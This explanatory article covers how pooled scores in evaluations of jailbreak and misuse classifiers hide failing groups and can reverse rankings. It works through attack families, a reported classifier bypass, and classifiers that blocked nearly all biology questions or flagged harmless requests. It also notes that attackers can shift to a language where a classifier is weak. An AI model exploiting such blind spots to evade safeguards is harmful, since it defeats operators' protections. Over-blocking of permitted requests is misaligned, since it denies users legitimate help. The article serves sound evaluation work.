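# How pooled scores hide failures in jailbreak and misuse classifier evaluations

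## What misuse classifiers do and how they are scored

A misuse classifier is a program that labels a prompt to an AI model, or the model's response, as harmful or harmless. Developers, who also call it a guardrail or a safety filter, use it mainly to protect large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but people get around the training with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. A separate classifier gives the company a second chance to catch the attempt. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, such classifiers are now standard for the most capable models.

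Anyone who relies on a classifier needs to know how much misuse it catches and how often it interferes with ordinary use. Evaluators usually test it on a large mixture of prompts from many sources and report one number for the whole mixture.

### Where the classifier sits

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), treats the classifier as a function that outputs either allow or block. If it blocks, the user receives a stock refusal instead of the model's answer. The classifier can read the prompt before the model runs, the response after the model writes it, or the model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. In each case, an attack succeeds only if the classifier allows the exchange and the model produces something harmful. A low attack success rate (the share of attack prompts that end in harmful help) may therefore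 be due as much to the model's own refusals as to the classifier.

Anthropic found that some attacks produced answers that looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a single classifier that reads both the prompt and the response. In tests with human attackers, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased compute by 50%. Anthropic then added a first-stage classifier that needs little compute. It reads the model's activations and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A classifier's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what happens after a flag. The first-stage classifier can raise many false alarms because its flags only send exchanges to the stronger classifier, which users don't notice.

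Classifiers that read activations, usually called probes, are small because they reuse what the main model has already computed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters. It gives a harm score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and raises an alert at the first token whose score passes a set level. The researchers tested it on long sessions in which an AI agent worked on computing tasks, cut into chunks that each held one request, action or explanation. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while a second language model that read the text of the sessions detected 72.7%. These are rates per chunk, which measure something different from rates per prompt or per conversation, even when all of them are called "detection rate".

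### What the errors cost

A classifier can miss harmful content or flag harmless content. A miss occurred after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, when researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass the model's cybersecurity classifiers. On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass gave an attacker little that was new because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

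Anthropic accepted many false alarms from the start. It sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". At launch, the margin for biology was so wide that the classifiers blocked almost every biology query, including people's questions about their own lab results, and sent it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85%.

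People disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more attack. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, built the BELLS benchmark to compare commercial classifiers. Its researchers argue in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that where safety is critical, a miss is much riskier than an occasional false alarm. A commenter on the post objected that people would be annoyed even at 99% accuracy. This objection is stronger at scale, because a system that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts blocks 10,000 in every million. Anthropic's two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use, or 500 in every million.

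### Four families of harmful input

"Harmful" covers inputs that have little in common. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, sorts them into four families:

- direct harmful requests, which ask openly for restricted content;
- jailbreaks, which present such a request in a way meant to get past the model's training;
- prompt injections, chiefly instructions planted in outside data that the model processes, such as an e-mail or a retrieved document;
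- extraction attacks, which try to make the model reveal hidden instructions or other information that its operator gave it.

The families differ in what a classifier has to detect, so a classifier that does well on one family may still miss the others. A direct request asks openly about a dangerous subject. A planted instruction may concern an everyday action, and the user whose assistant reads it may have done nothing wrong. An extraction attempt need not involve a dangerous subject.

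### From four counts to five scores

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 1,000 prompts, 200 harmful and 800 harmless. Each prompt has a reference label, which the tester treats as correct. Comparing the classifier's decisions with these labels gives four counts.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 150 true positives | 50 false negatives | 200 |
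| Harmless prompts | 40 false positives | 760 true negatives | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the classifier got right, here (150 + 760) / 1,000, or 91%. A classifier that flagged nothing would reach 80%, so 91% is less impressive than it sounds.

The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags (150 / 200, or 75%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags (40 / 800, or 5%). Each rate uses only one row of the table. Papers often report the complements of these rates under other names. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) calls the share of harmful prompts that are not flagged, here 25%, the "missed-attack rate", and the survey by Wang and colleagues calls the corresponding figure for jailbreaks the "pass guardrail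 rate". The share of harmless prompts that are not flagged, here 95%, is the benign pass rate, or specificity.

Precision runs down a column instead. It is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 150 / 190, or 78.9%. F1 combines precision with the detection rate in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of the two is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) = 76.9%

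True negatives appear nowhere in F1.

Precision, F1 and accuracy all depend on the share of test prompts that are harmful. If the same classifier, with its 75% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate, screens 100,000 prompts of which only 100 are harmful, it catches 75 of them and wrongly flags 4,995 harmless ones. Precision drops from 78.9% to about 1.5% and F1 drops to about 3%, while accuracy rises to 95%. Precision on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary traffic, where misuse is rare.

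Any mistakes in the reference labels also affect all five scores. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude judge its own conversations and used a stronger classifier's verdicts as the reference labels. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had flagged, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Among high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%, so the overall rate was a poor guide to performance on the conversations that mattered most.

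### Thresholds and AUC

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe flagged 71.2% of jailbreaks and 6.8% of harmless prompts. At 0.9, it flagged 59.5% and 3.7%. A detection rate is therefore nearly meaningless without its false-positive rate, because anyone can raise it by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. Before comparing detection rates, Alfano and colleagues calibrated thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

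AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a classifier ranks items, without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every harmful item scores above every harmless one, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Users, however, experience the classifier's decisions at one threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee that the operator chose that threshold well.

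The calculation is impossible for some classifiers because they return a decision without a score. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails and found that several commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, work this way. It reported the detection rate, false-positive rate and F1 instead.

### How a mixed benchmark produces one number

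Most testers collect datasets that other groups published for other purposes, convert them to one format and label each prompt harmful or harmless. Fomin's benchmark is typical, combining 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them harmful. Fomin then merged one very small dataset into another, leaving 17: six with only harmful prompts, five with only harmless prompts and six with both.

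The datasets range from 400 prompts (HarmBench) to 15,000. Fomin capped most of the large ones at 10,000 to keep the computation manageable. So the mix (each dataset's share of the test) depends on what others had published and what the computers could handle, not on how often each kind of attack happens or how much damage it does.

Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every dataset had served as the test. The combined results gave an accuracy of 81.8% and an AUC of 0.912. These are pooled scores, which are calculated over all test items together, regardless of which group each item belongs to. A group can be a family of attacks, a language or a source dataset. In the pooled accuracy, one dataset of 15,000 prompts counts as much as 37 datasets the size of HarmBench.

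Some datasets contain only harmful or only harmless requests. On a wholly harmful dataset, accuracy is the detection rate, so the probe's 90.8% accuracy on AdvBench, a set of 520 direct harmful requests, means that it caught 90.8% of them. On a wholly harmless dataset, accuracy is one minus the false-positive rate, so 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, means that it wrongly flagged 0.4%. A column headed "accuracy" thus holds two different quantities, and the pooled figure combines them. Neither kind of dataset can show whether the classifier tells harmful from harmless requests within that source, and AUC is undefined for both because there are no pairs of harmful and harmless requests to compare.

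A classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on all six datasets that contain only harmful examples. Deepset's prompt-injection detector, one of the products Fomin tested, came close to doing this. It flagged 99.8% of direct harmful requests and 82.4% of harmless prompts.

Single-label datasets create a second problem when they also supply the training data. If every prompt from an archive of office e-mail is harmless, a classifier can learn to recognise office e-mail instead of harm. Fomin found that a simple program could use the model's activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from 89.1% of the time. The probe's AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 on datasets it had never seen. Single-label datasets explain only part of this gap. On five datasets that contain both labels, accuracy still fell by 12.5 percentage points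 when the probe had no training examples from the dataset being tested.

BELLS computes a single score by giving 25% weight to detection of jailbreaks, 25% to detection of direct harmful requests, and 50% to the false-positive rate on plainly worded harmless prompts. CeSIA's researchers exclude harmless questions in jailbreak form because they consider even an innocent request ambiguous in that form. They also report that some of the classifiers flagged everything in jailbreak form, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but the score does not reflect this fault.

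The invented test of 1,000 prompts has a similar blind spot. Suppose that 50 of its 200 harmful prompts carry planted instructions, and that the classifier misses all 50 and catches every other harmful prompt. The table would stay the same, as it would if the classifier instead missed a quarter of each family. Accuracy is 91% and F1 is 76.9% in both cases, though the first classifier offers no protection against planted instructions. A single score therefore doesn't show how well a classifier detects any one kind of misuse.

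## How an average hides a failing group and can reverse a ranking

A pooled detection rate is a weighted average of the detection rates in the groups. Each group's weight is its share of the harmful prompts, so the mix of the test determines how much each failure counts. With k groups, where w is a group's share and d is its detection rate,

pooled detection rate = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + … + wₖ × dₖ

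and the shares add up to 1.

### What a small group can hide

Suppose that 2% of the harmful prompts in a test are in one language. The classifier detects 10% of these and 97% of the rest. Its pooled detection rate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 97% = 95.3%

If the classifier handled the weak language as well as the others, its pooled score would be 97%. Failing almost completely in that language lowers the score by only 1.7 percentage points, which a reader could easily attribute to chance or a slightly higher threshold.

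The pooled rate does limit how bad things can be in a large group. At 95.3%, the classifier missed 4.7% of the harmful prompts, so it may have missed every prompt in any group that makes up 4.7% of them or less. In a larger group with share w, the detection rate must be at least

(pooled rate − (1 − w)) / w

A group's detection rate is at its lowest possible value if every miss fell in that group. For example, if a classifier misses 4.7% of all harmful prompts, a group that supplies 10% of those prompts must have a detection rate of at least 53%. Readers can calculate this minimum only if the tester publishes each group's share of the harmful prompts.

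Other scores weight the groups differently. In a pooled false-positive rate, a group's weight is its share of the harmless prompts, and in accuracy it is its share of all prompts. In precision, a group's weight is its share of the prompts that the classifier flagged, so two classifiers tested on the same prompts can give the same groups different weights.

### Rules that give weak groups more weight

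A tester can use a different kind of average. For example, nine of ten groups might have a detection rate of 97% and the tenth a rate of 10%, with the failing group again supplying 2% of the harmful prompts.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | weight each group by its share | 95.3% |
| Macro-average | add the ten rates and divide by ten | 88.3% |
| Geometric mean | take the tenth root of their product | 77.3% |
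| Harmonic mean | 10 / (9/0.97 + 1/0.10) | 51.9% |
| Minimum | take the lowest rate | 10% |

The harmonic mean is low because its denominator is the sum of the reciprocals of the group rates. The failing group contributes 10 to that sum, more than the 9.3 from the other nine groups together. A reader who sees 51.9% can't tell whether one group failed badly or all ten were mediocre. The minimum shows the 10% rate, but it ignores the other nine groups and is noisy when groups are small. None of the five scores identifies the group that failed.

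HiveTrace, which develops guardrails and runs a public leaderboard for them, uses several of these rules in turn. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless items that the guardrail passes. It then takes the harmonic mean of the dataset scores in each group, and finally the geometric mean of the group scores. HiveTrace explains the second step by saying that "the weakest dataset defines the group score". That is roughly true of small groups, since two datasets at 97% and 10% give a group score of 18.1%, but the weakest dataset has less influence as more are added.

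In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, the same developers (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) applied these rules to 35 guardrails, including their own, and reported results for 19 groups drawn from 44 datasets. The table below lists the six guardrails with the highest final scores. Their published group scores are enough to calculate what the other rules would have given.

| Guardrail | Geometric mean (published) | Macro-average | Lowest group score |
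|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.764 | 0.810 | 0.157 |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.755 | 0.777 | 0.394 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.326 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.742 | 0.784 | 0.192 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.726 | 0.790 | 0.108 |

Of these six guardrails, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B ranks last by the geometric mean, second by the macro-average and last by the minimum. OpenGuardrails ranks last by the macro-average and first by the minimum. The guardrails' decisions are the same in every column, so the rankings differ only because the rule does.

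Most of the low scores come from RTP-LX, a multilingual collection that is the weakest group for five of the six guardrails. The median guardrail flagged 90.5% of the Russian responses in RTP-LX that were labelled harmless. When nearly every guardrail fails in the same way, the labels may be wrong. If they are, a rule that gives more weight to the weakest group also gives more weight to the labelling errors.

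The ranking also depends on which groups are included. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third across all 19 groups, but fifth when the three that are HiveTrace's own internal test sets are left out. Its lead over the fourth-place guardrail, 0.7432 to 0.7420, is also much smaller than the variation Oblakov and colleagues saw on one of their tests when they retrained the model with different random seeds.

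The geometric mean can also heavily penalise specialised tools. Five detectors built for prompt injection have final scores below 0.01, because a near-zero score in any group pulls down the whole product. These scores are a good reason not to use the detectors as general guardrails, but they are of little use to someone who wants a prompt-injection detector to run alongside other classifiers.

A macro-average gives groups equal weight, but it doesn't fix a poor score within a group. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that reads the full record of an AI agent's actions and judges whether the agent behaved safely. Their headline figure is the macro-average of F1 on six benchmarks of 289 to 2,653 records. They chose equal weights so that the largest benchmark, AgentHazard, would not dominate. It supplies 49% of the harmful records but gets only a sixth of the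 weight. The guardrail scored 88.2, the best result in the comparison, but its scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 62.8 on OpenAgentSafety to 99.4 on ATBench.

A program that flags every record would have a macro-average F1 of 79.8, calculated from the published counts of harmful and harmless records in each benchmark. That is higher than the scores of 16 of the 19 systems that Jiang and colleagues compared with RePolicy. On OpenAgentSafety it would score 79.1, better than every system in the comparison, including RePolicy. Weighting the benchmarks equally does not prevent these high scores, because most records in these benchmarks are harmful and AgentHazard has no harmless records, so flagging everything lowers precision only slightly.

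### The case for the pooled score

Pooling makes sense when the test has the same mix as real traffic, because the pooled detection rate then estimates the share of future misuse that the classifier will catch. In that case, an operator who considers every miss equally harmful should choose the classifier with the higher pooled rate.

Choosing by the minimum can lead this operator to pick a much worse classifier. A rival that detects 60% of harmful prompts in every language would have a minimum of 60%, against 10% for the classifier with one weak language. But out of 5,000 harmful prompts with the same mix as before, the rival would miss 2,000 and the other classifier would miss 237.

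The pooled rate is also precise because it uses all the data. With 5,000 harmful prompts, the 95% margin of error on the 95.3% rate is about 0.6 percentage points. Only 100 of those prompts are in the weak language, so the margin on its 10% rate is about six points.

Whether this precision is useful depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates two quantities that benchmark reports often confuse. As the news site ExecutiveGov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is estimated performance across a broader population of similar questions. A pooled score measures the first directly. To estimate the second, the tester has to know what the broader population looks like, which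 is hard for misuse.

The main difficulty is that misusers can switch to a language once they learn that the classifier is weak in it. If the weak language grows from 2% to 50% of harmful prompts, the pooled detection rate falls from 95.3% to 53.5%, although the classifier hasn't changed. Someone who can try several languages also needs only one of them to work. This is a reason to measure what an attack costs instead of how many attacks fail on average. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks the safeguards of leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

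Many misusers don't adapt but ask openly and give up when the classifier blocks them. An operator might reasonably estimate the mix from recent traffic, though the operator mostly sees the misuse that the classifier catches. In the example, the weak language supplies 2% of the harmful prompts but only 0.2% of those the classifier flags. An operator who relied on flagged traffic would underestimate the weak language's share by a factor of ten and give the failing group even less weight.

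The argument for pooling is stronger for false positives. People with ordinary requests have no reason to look for prompts that a classifier wrongly flags, so a pooled false-positive rate from a representative sample of ordinary traffic is likely to stay accurate for longer than a pooled detection rate. The average can still hide that one group of users bears most of the false alarms.

### How the worse classifier can come out ahead

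Differences in the mix of prompts can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two companies each test their own classifier on 1,000 harmful prompts. Company A uses 900 direct requests and 100 disguised ones, while Company B uses 100 direct and 900 disguised.

| Harmful prompts | Classifier A detects | Classifier B detects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 855 of 900 (95%) | 98 of 100 (98%) |
| Disguised | 30 of 100 (30%) | 405 of 900 (45%) |
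| All | 885 of 1,000 (88.5%) | 503 of 1,000 (50.3%) |

B detects both kinds of prompt better than A does, but A's overall score is 38.2 points higher, so a customer who compared only the overall scores would buy the worse classifier.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900.

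The best-known case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) recounts that the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, which looked like discrimination against women. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In four of the six largest departments, women had the higher admission rate. One of those four admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male applicants. This is a looser version of Simpson's paradox, because men still had the higher rate in some departments.

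The mix of groups can reverse a ranking only if the groups differ enough in difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives an example in which a treatment raises the recovery rate from about 57% to 61% in men and from 40% to 44% in women. Untreated men still recover more often than treated women, so a sample with many untreated men and many treated women can make the treatment look useless. For classifiers, a reversal requires the worse classifier to do better on easy prompts than the better classifier does on hard ones. In the classifier example, A detects 95% of direct requests and B detects only 45% of disguised ones, so a reversal is possible.

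Sometimes pooling hides a difference without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be fairer in one respect makes it less fair in others. An analysis of all contexts combined found no such side effect. Separate analyses found significant harm in ambiguous contexts, where the model became less fair on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

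### Splitting a gap into mix and performance

When two tests contain different mixes of groups, a reader can calculate how much of the gap between their average scores comes from the difference in mix. Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for this in 1955. Demographers needed it to compare death rates between populations with different age structures, because an older population can have a higher overall death rate even if it is healthier at every age.

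Kitagawa's method, as Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set it out, divides the gap into two sums over the groups. For classifiers these are

mix part = sum of (average of the two detection rates) × (A's share − B's share)

performance part = sum of (average of the two shares) × (A's detection rate − B's detection rate)

In the example, A's test has 80 percentage points more direct requests than B's and 80 points fewer disguised ones. The average detection rates are 96.5% for direct requests and 37.5% for disguised ones, so the mix part is

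96.5 × 0.8 − 37.5 × 0.8 = 77.2 − 30.0 = +47.2 points

Each kind of prompt has an average share of one half, so the performance part is

0.5 × (95 − 98) + 0.5 × (30 − 45) = −1.5 − 7.5 = −9.0 points

A's easier test gives it an advantage of 47.2 points, and its worse performance reduces that by 9.0, leaving the gap of 38.2 points. If both companies had used equal numbers of direct and disguised requests, A would have detected 62.5% and B 71.5%, the same 9.0-point difference.

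The calculation needs only the detection rate and the number of prompts in each group, so anyone can do it from a published table without seeing the prompts. Both tests must include some prompts of each kind. If B's test had contained no direct requests, we could not calculate how well B detects them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies a similar split to models that perform worse in a new setting, such as a model trained on data from one US state and used in another. It compares performance only on the kinds of input that occur in both settings.

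The size of each part also depends on the weights. Kitagawa's weights are averages of the two tests' values. The performance part is −4.2 points if A's mix is used for both classifiers and −13.8 if B's mix is used. It is negative with either mix because B is better in both groups. When each classifier is better in one group, the sign can change with the mix. Suppose that A detects 99% of direct requests and 30% of disguised ones, while B detects 95% and 45%. A then scores 2.1 points higher than B on A's mix and 13.1 points lower on B's.

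Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, studied this problem in the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a more general method that economists use to explain wage gaps. They showed that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion, and that small samples, badly specified models and contrived numbers do not fully explain these reversals. Anyone who splits a gap between classifiers should therefore calculate the performance part using each test's mix of attacks. If the sign changes, which classifier is better depends on which attacks the operator expects.

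### Running both classifiers on the same items

A shared test set prevents this kind of reversal for detection rates. Let a be A's detection rate in a group and b be B's. Because both classifiers receive the same prompts, the group's share w is the same for both, and

A's pooled rate − B's pooled rate = w₁ × (a₁ − b₁) + w₂ × (a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ × (aₖ − bₖ)

If A is at least as good as B in every group and better in at least one, then no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, because no share is negative. A's pooled rate must therefore be higher. The same proof works for accuracy, weighted by shares of all items, and for the false-positive rate, weighted by shares of harmless items.

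The proof applies only when one classifier is at least as good as the other in every group. If A does better on some groups and B on others, the mix of groups still determines which has the higher pooled rate. A pooled score can also hide a failing group as easily on a shared test as on separate ones.

A shared test also lets the tester compare the two classifiers item by item. *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for evaluating medical imaging models, notes that such paired data need different statistical methods from a comparison between groups of patients.

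#### When some verdicts are missing

The proof also requires a verdict from both classifiers on every item, and guardrails don't always return one. Oblakov and colleagues scored each model only on the items for which it gave a usable verdict. Of the 1,540 combinations of guardrail and dataset, 81 had some items missing and one had no score. In the worst case, a guardrail gave no usable verdict on 421 of 1,709 items, or 24.6%. Leaving these items out can raise a score, but never lower it, compared with counting them as errors.

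Gaps of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose classifiers A and B have the detection rates in the table of direct and disguised requests, and both run on 500 direct and 500 disguised prompts. B gives a verdict on all of them and detects 71.5%. A gives no usable verdict on 250 of the disguised prompts and detects 30% of the other 250. On the remaining 750 prompts, A's detection rate is 73.3%, so it appears to beat B. If the tester counts the missing verdicts as misses, A's rate is 55%.

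A missing score can have an even larger effect. WildGuard, one of the guardrails in the comparison, had no score for the Russian responses in the PolyGuard dataset. Oblakov and colleagues left that part out, which gave WildGuard a score of 0.834 for the PolyGuard group. If they had entered a zero instead, the harmonic mean would have made the group score zero, and the geometric mean would then have made WildGuard's final score zero, whatever its other results.

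Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring a valid label from every system on all 7,369 records. Where that isn't possible, a tester can score missing verdicts by what would happen in use. A deployed system that receives no verdict must either allow or block the message. If it allows the message, a missing verdict on a harmful prompt counts as a miss. If it blocks the message, a missing verdict counts as a detection on a harmful prompt and a false positive on a harmless one.

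#### Why F1 can still reverse

The F1 ranking of two classifiers can reverse even when both give a verdict on every item. In the example below, each group has 100 harmful and 400 harmless items.

| | A: true / false positives | A: F1 | B: true / false positives | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90 / 10 | 0.90 | 88 / 12 | 0.88 |
| Group 2 | 50 / 350 | 0.20 | 10 / 0 | 0.18 |
| Both groups | 140 / 360 | 0.40 | 98 / 12 | 0.63 |

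A has the higher F1 in both groups, but B has the higher pooled F1. To see why, write F1 in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (harmful items + flagged items)

Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the group F1 scores. Each group's weight is proportional to its number of harmful items plus the number of items the classifier flags in it, so the weights depend partly on the classifier's own decisions. Group 2 has 100 harmful items. A flags 400 items there, which gives the group 500 / 700, or 71%, of the weight in A's pooled score. B flags only 10, so the group has 110 / 310, or 35%, of the weight in B's.

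The pooled ranking is probably more useful here. In group 2, A detects 50% of the harmful items but also flags 350 of the 400 harmless ones (87.5%), which few operators would tolerate. B detects only 10% of the harmful items but flags no harmless ones. Their F1 scores in this group, 0.20 and 0.18, are too close to show this trade-off, but the detection and false-positive rates make it clear. Artificial Analysis, in a guardrail benchmark produced with NVIDIA, publishes the detection rate and the share of harmless content allowed alongside its aggregate score, because the right balance depends on the product.

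Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, examined this behaviour in a wider family of scores that divide one sum by another. They studied training, where developers often improve a model's average score on small pieces of data in the hope of improving its score on the whole. This works for accuracy, because every item adds exactly 1 to the denominator, but it can fail for F1, because the amount an item adds depends on what the model predicted. They proved that if each piece is a single item, the average of a slightly adjusted F1 is almost the same as accuracy. A macro-average of F1 therefore depends on how finely the tester divides the data.

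AUC can reverse on a shared test set too, because it compares items from different groups with each other.

### When to trust the group table

The group results are not always a better guide to detection than the pooled result, though they have seemed so up to this point. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that we can't tell from the numbers alone whether to use the grouped or the pooled table, because the answer depends on what caused the numbers.

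Pearl compares two medical studies that could produce identical tables. In one, the groups are men and women, and sex affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. The table split by sex is the right one to use, because the combined table mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of sex. In the other study, the groups are patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. The combined table is the right one to use there, because separating the patients by blood pressure would remove part of the drug's real effect.

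Under Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, the group table can be trusted if the treatment does not affect the grouping and the grouping accounts for every route by which something else could create a misleading link between treatment and outcome. In a classifier comparison, the treatment is the choice of classifier and the outcome is whether it detects the prompt. In the example with two companies, each prompt was direct or disguised before any classifier saw it, so the choice of classifier could not affect the grouping. Whether a prompt was disguised did affect both which classifier received it and how hard it was to detect. If nothing else differed between the two tests, the group table correctly shows that B is better.

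Deploying a classifier can change the mix of prompts, just as the drug affected blood pressure. For example, if B reliably blocks direct requests, misusers may switch to disguised ones. Pearl states a theorem that an action that makes an event more likely in every group must also make it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. Because misusers who adapt do change those sizes, B could replace A, detect a larger share of each kind of prompt, and still catch a smaller share of all harmful prompts than A did.

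The group table then shows which classifier better detects a given kind of prompt, while the combined table shows what share of harmful prompts each classifier catches after people have reacted to it. A lower combined rate wouldn't prove that the change was a mistake, because A would have caught even fewer of the disguised prompts, and some misusers may have given up altogether.

Finer groups don't always help. Pearl describes an imaginary study in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again when each age group is split by parents' income. The ranking of two classifiers tested separately could likewise reverse when the results are split by attack type, then reverse again when they are further split by language. A reader could not tell from the tables when to stop splitting.

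Running both classifiers on every item avoids this problem for detection rates and false-positive rates, because a prompt's properties then can't affect which classifier receives it. But this method can't show how misusers will change their prompts once one of the classifiers is in use.

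## Why AUC on mixed datasets can exceed AUC on every part

Pooled AUC can be higher or lower than the AUC on every dataset in the pool, whereas a pooled detection rate is an average of the group rates and always lies between the lowest and the highest. For example, a classifier can have an AUC of 0.60 on each of two datasets and 0.88 on the two combined. The increase comes from pairs that match a harmful item from one dataset with a harmless item from the other, which neither separate AUC includes.

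### Counting the pairs

AUC compares a random harmful item with a random harmless one. The chance that the harmful item comes from group g is that group's share of all harmful items, and the chance that the harmless item comes from group h is that group's share of all harmless items. Multiplying the two shares gives the weight of each pairing, so

pooled AUC = sum over every g and h of (g's share of harmful items) × (h's share of harmless items) × AUC(g, h)

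AUC(g, h) is the probability that a random harmful item from group g scores higher than a random harmless item from group h. When g and h are the same group, this is that group's ordinary AUC.

Suppose a tester combines two datasets of 1,000 items each. One contains mostly everyday questions and is 10% harmful. The other comes from attack testing and is 90% harmful. The classifier has an AUC of 0.60 on each, only slightly better than guessing, but it gives higher scores to everything in the attack dataset.

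| Harmful item from | Harmless item from | Pairs | AUC | Share × AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Everyday | 90,000 (9%) | 0.60 | 0.054 |
| Attack | Attack | 90,000 (9%) | 0.60 | 0.054 |
| Attack | Everyday | 810,000 (81%) | 0.95 | 0.770 |
| Everyday | Attack | 10,000 (1%) | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Pooled | | 1,000,000 | | 0.879 |

In the last pairing, the classifier does far worse than guessing because it ranks most harmless items from the attack dataset above harmful everyday ones. This has almost no effect on the mixed-dataset AUC, since that pairing contains only 1% of the pairs.

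A program that only identified which dataset each item came from would do even better. Suppose it scored every item in the attack dataset 1 and every other item 0. Pairs within a dataset would tie and count as half, adding 0.09. Pairs of a harmful item from the attack dataset and a harmless item from the other would be ranked correctly, adding 0.81. The program would have a pooled AUC of 0.90, even though it couldn't tell harmful items from harmless ones within either dataset.

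As the number of groups grows, cross-group pairs make up a larger share of all pairs. If k groups have the same size and the same share of harmful items, only one pair in k comes from within a group. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an extreme example from research on whether a language model's certainty predicts that its answer is right. The model answered each question several times, and on average 99.05% of the pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions. For one measure of certainty, the AUC was 0.583 within questions, 0.801 between questions and 0.799 pooled. The pooled figure almost entirely measures how well certainty separates easy questions from hard ones.

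### When each dataset has only one label

In the extreme case, all the harmful items come from one dataset and all the harmless items from another. Every comparison between a harmful and a harmless item is then also a comparison between the two datasets, so a program that recognises the source gets a perfect AUC of 1. The tester can't check for this by computing a separate AUC for each dataset, because AUC requires both harmful and harmless items and each dataset contains only one of the two.

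This has happened in medicine. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on AI models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different datasets, and the models had learned to tell the datasets apart.

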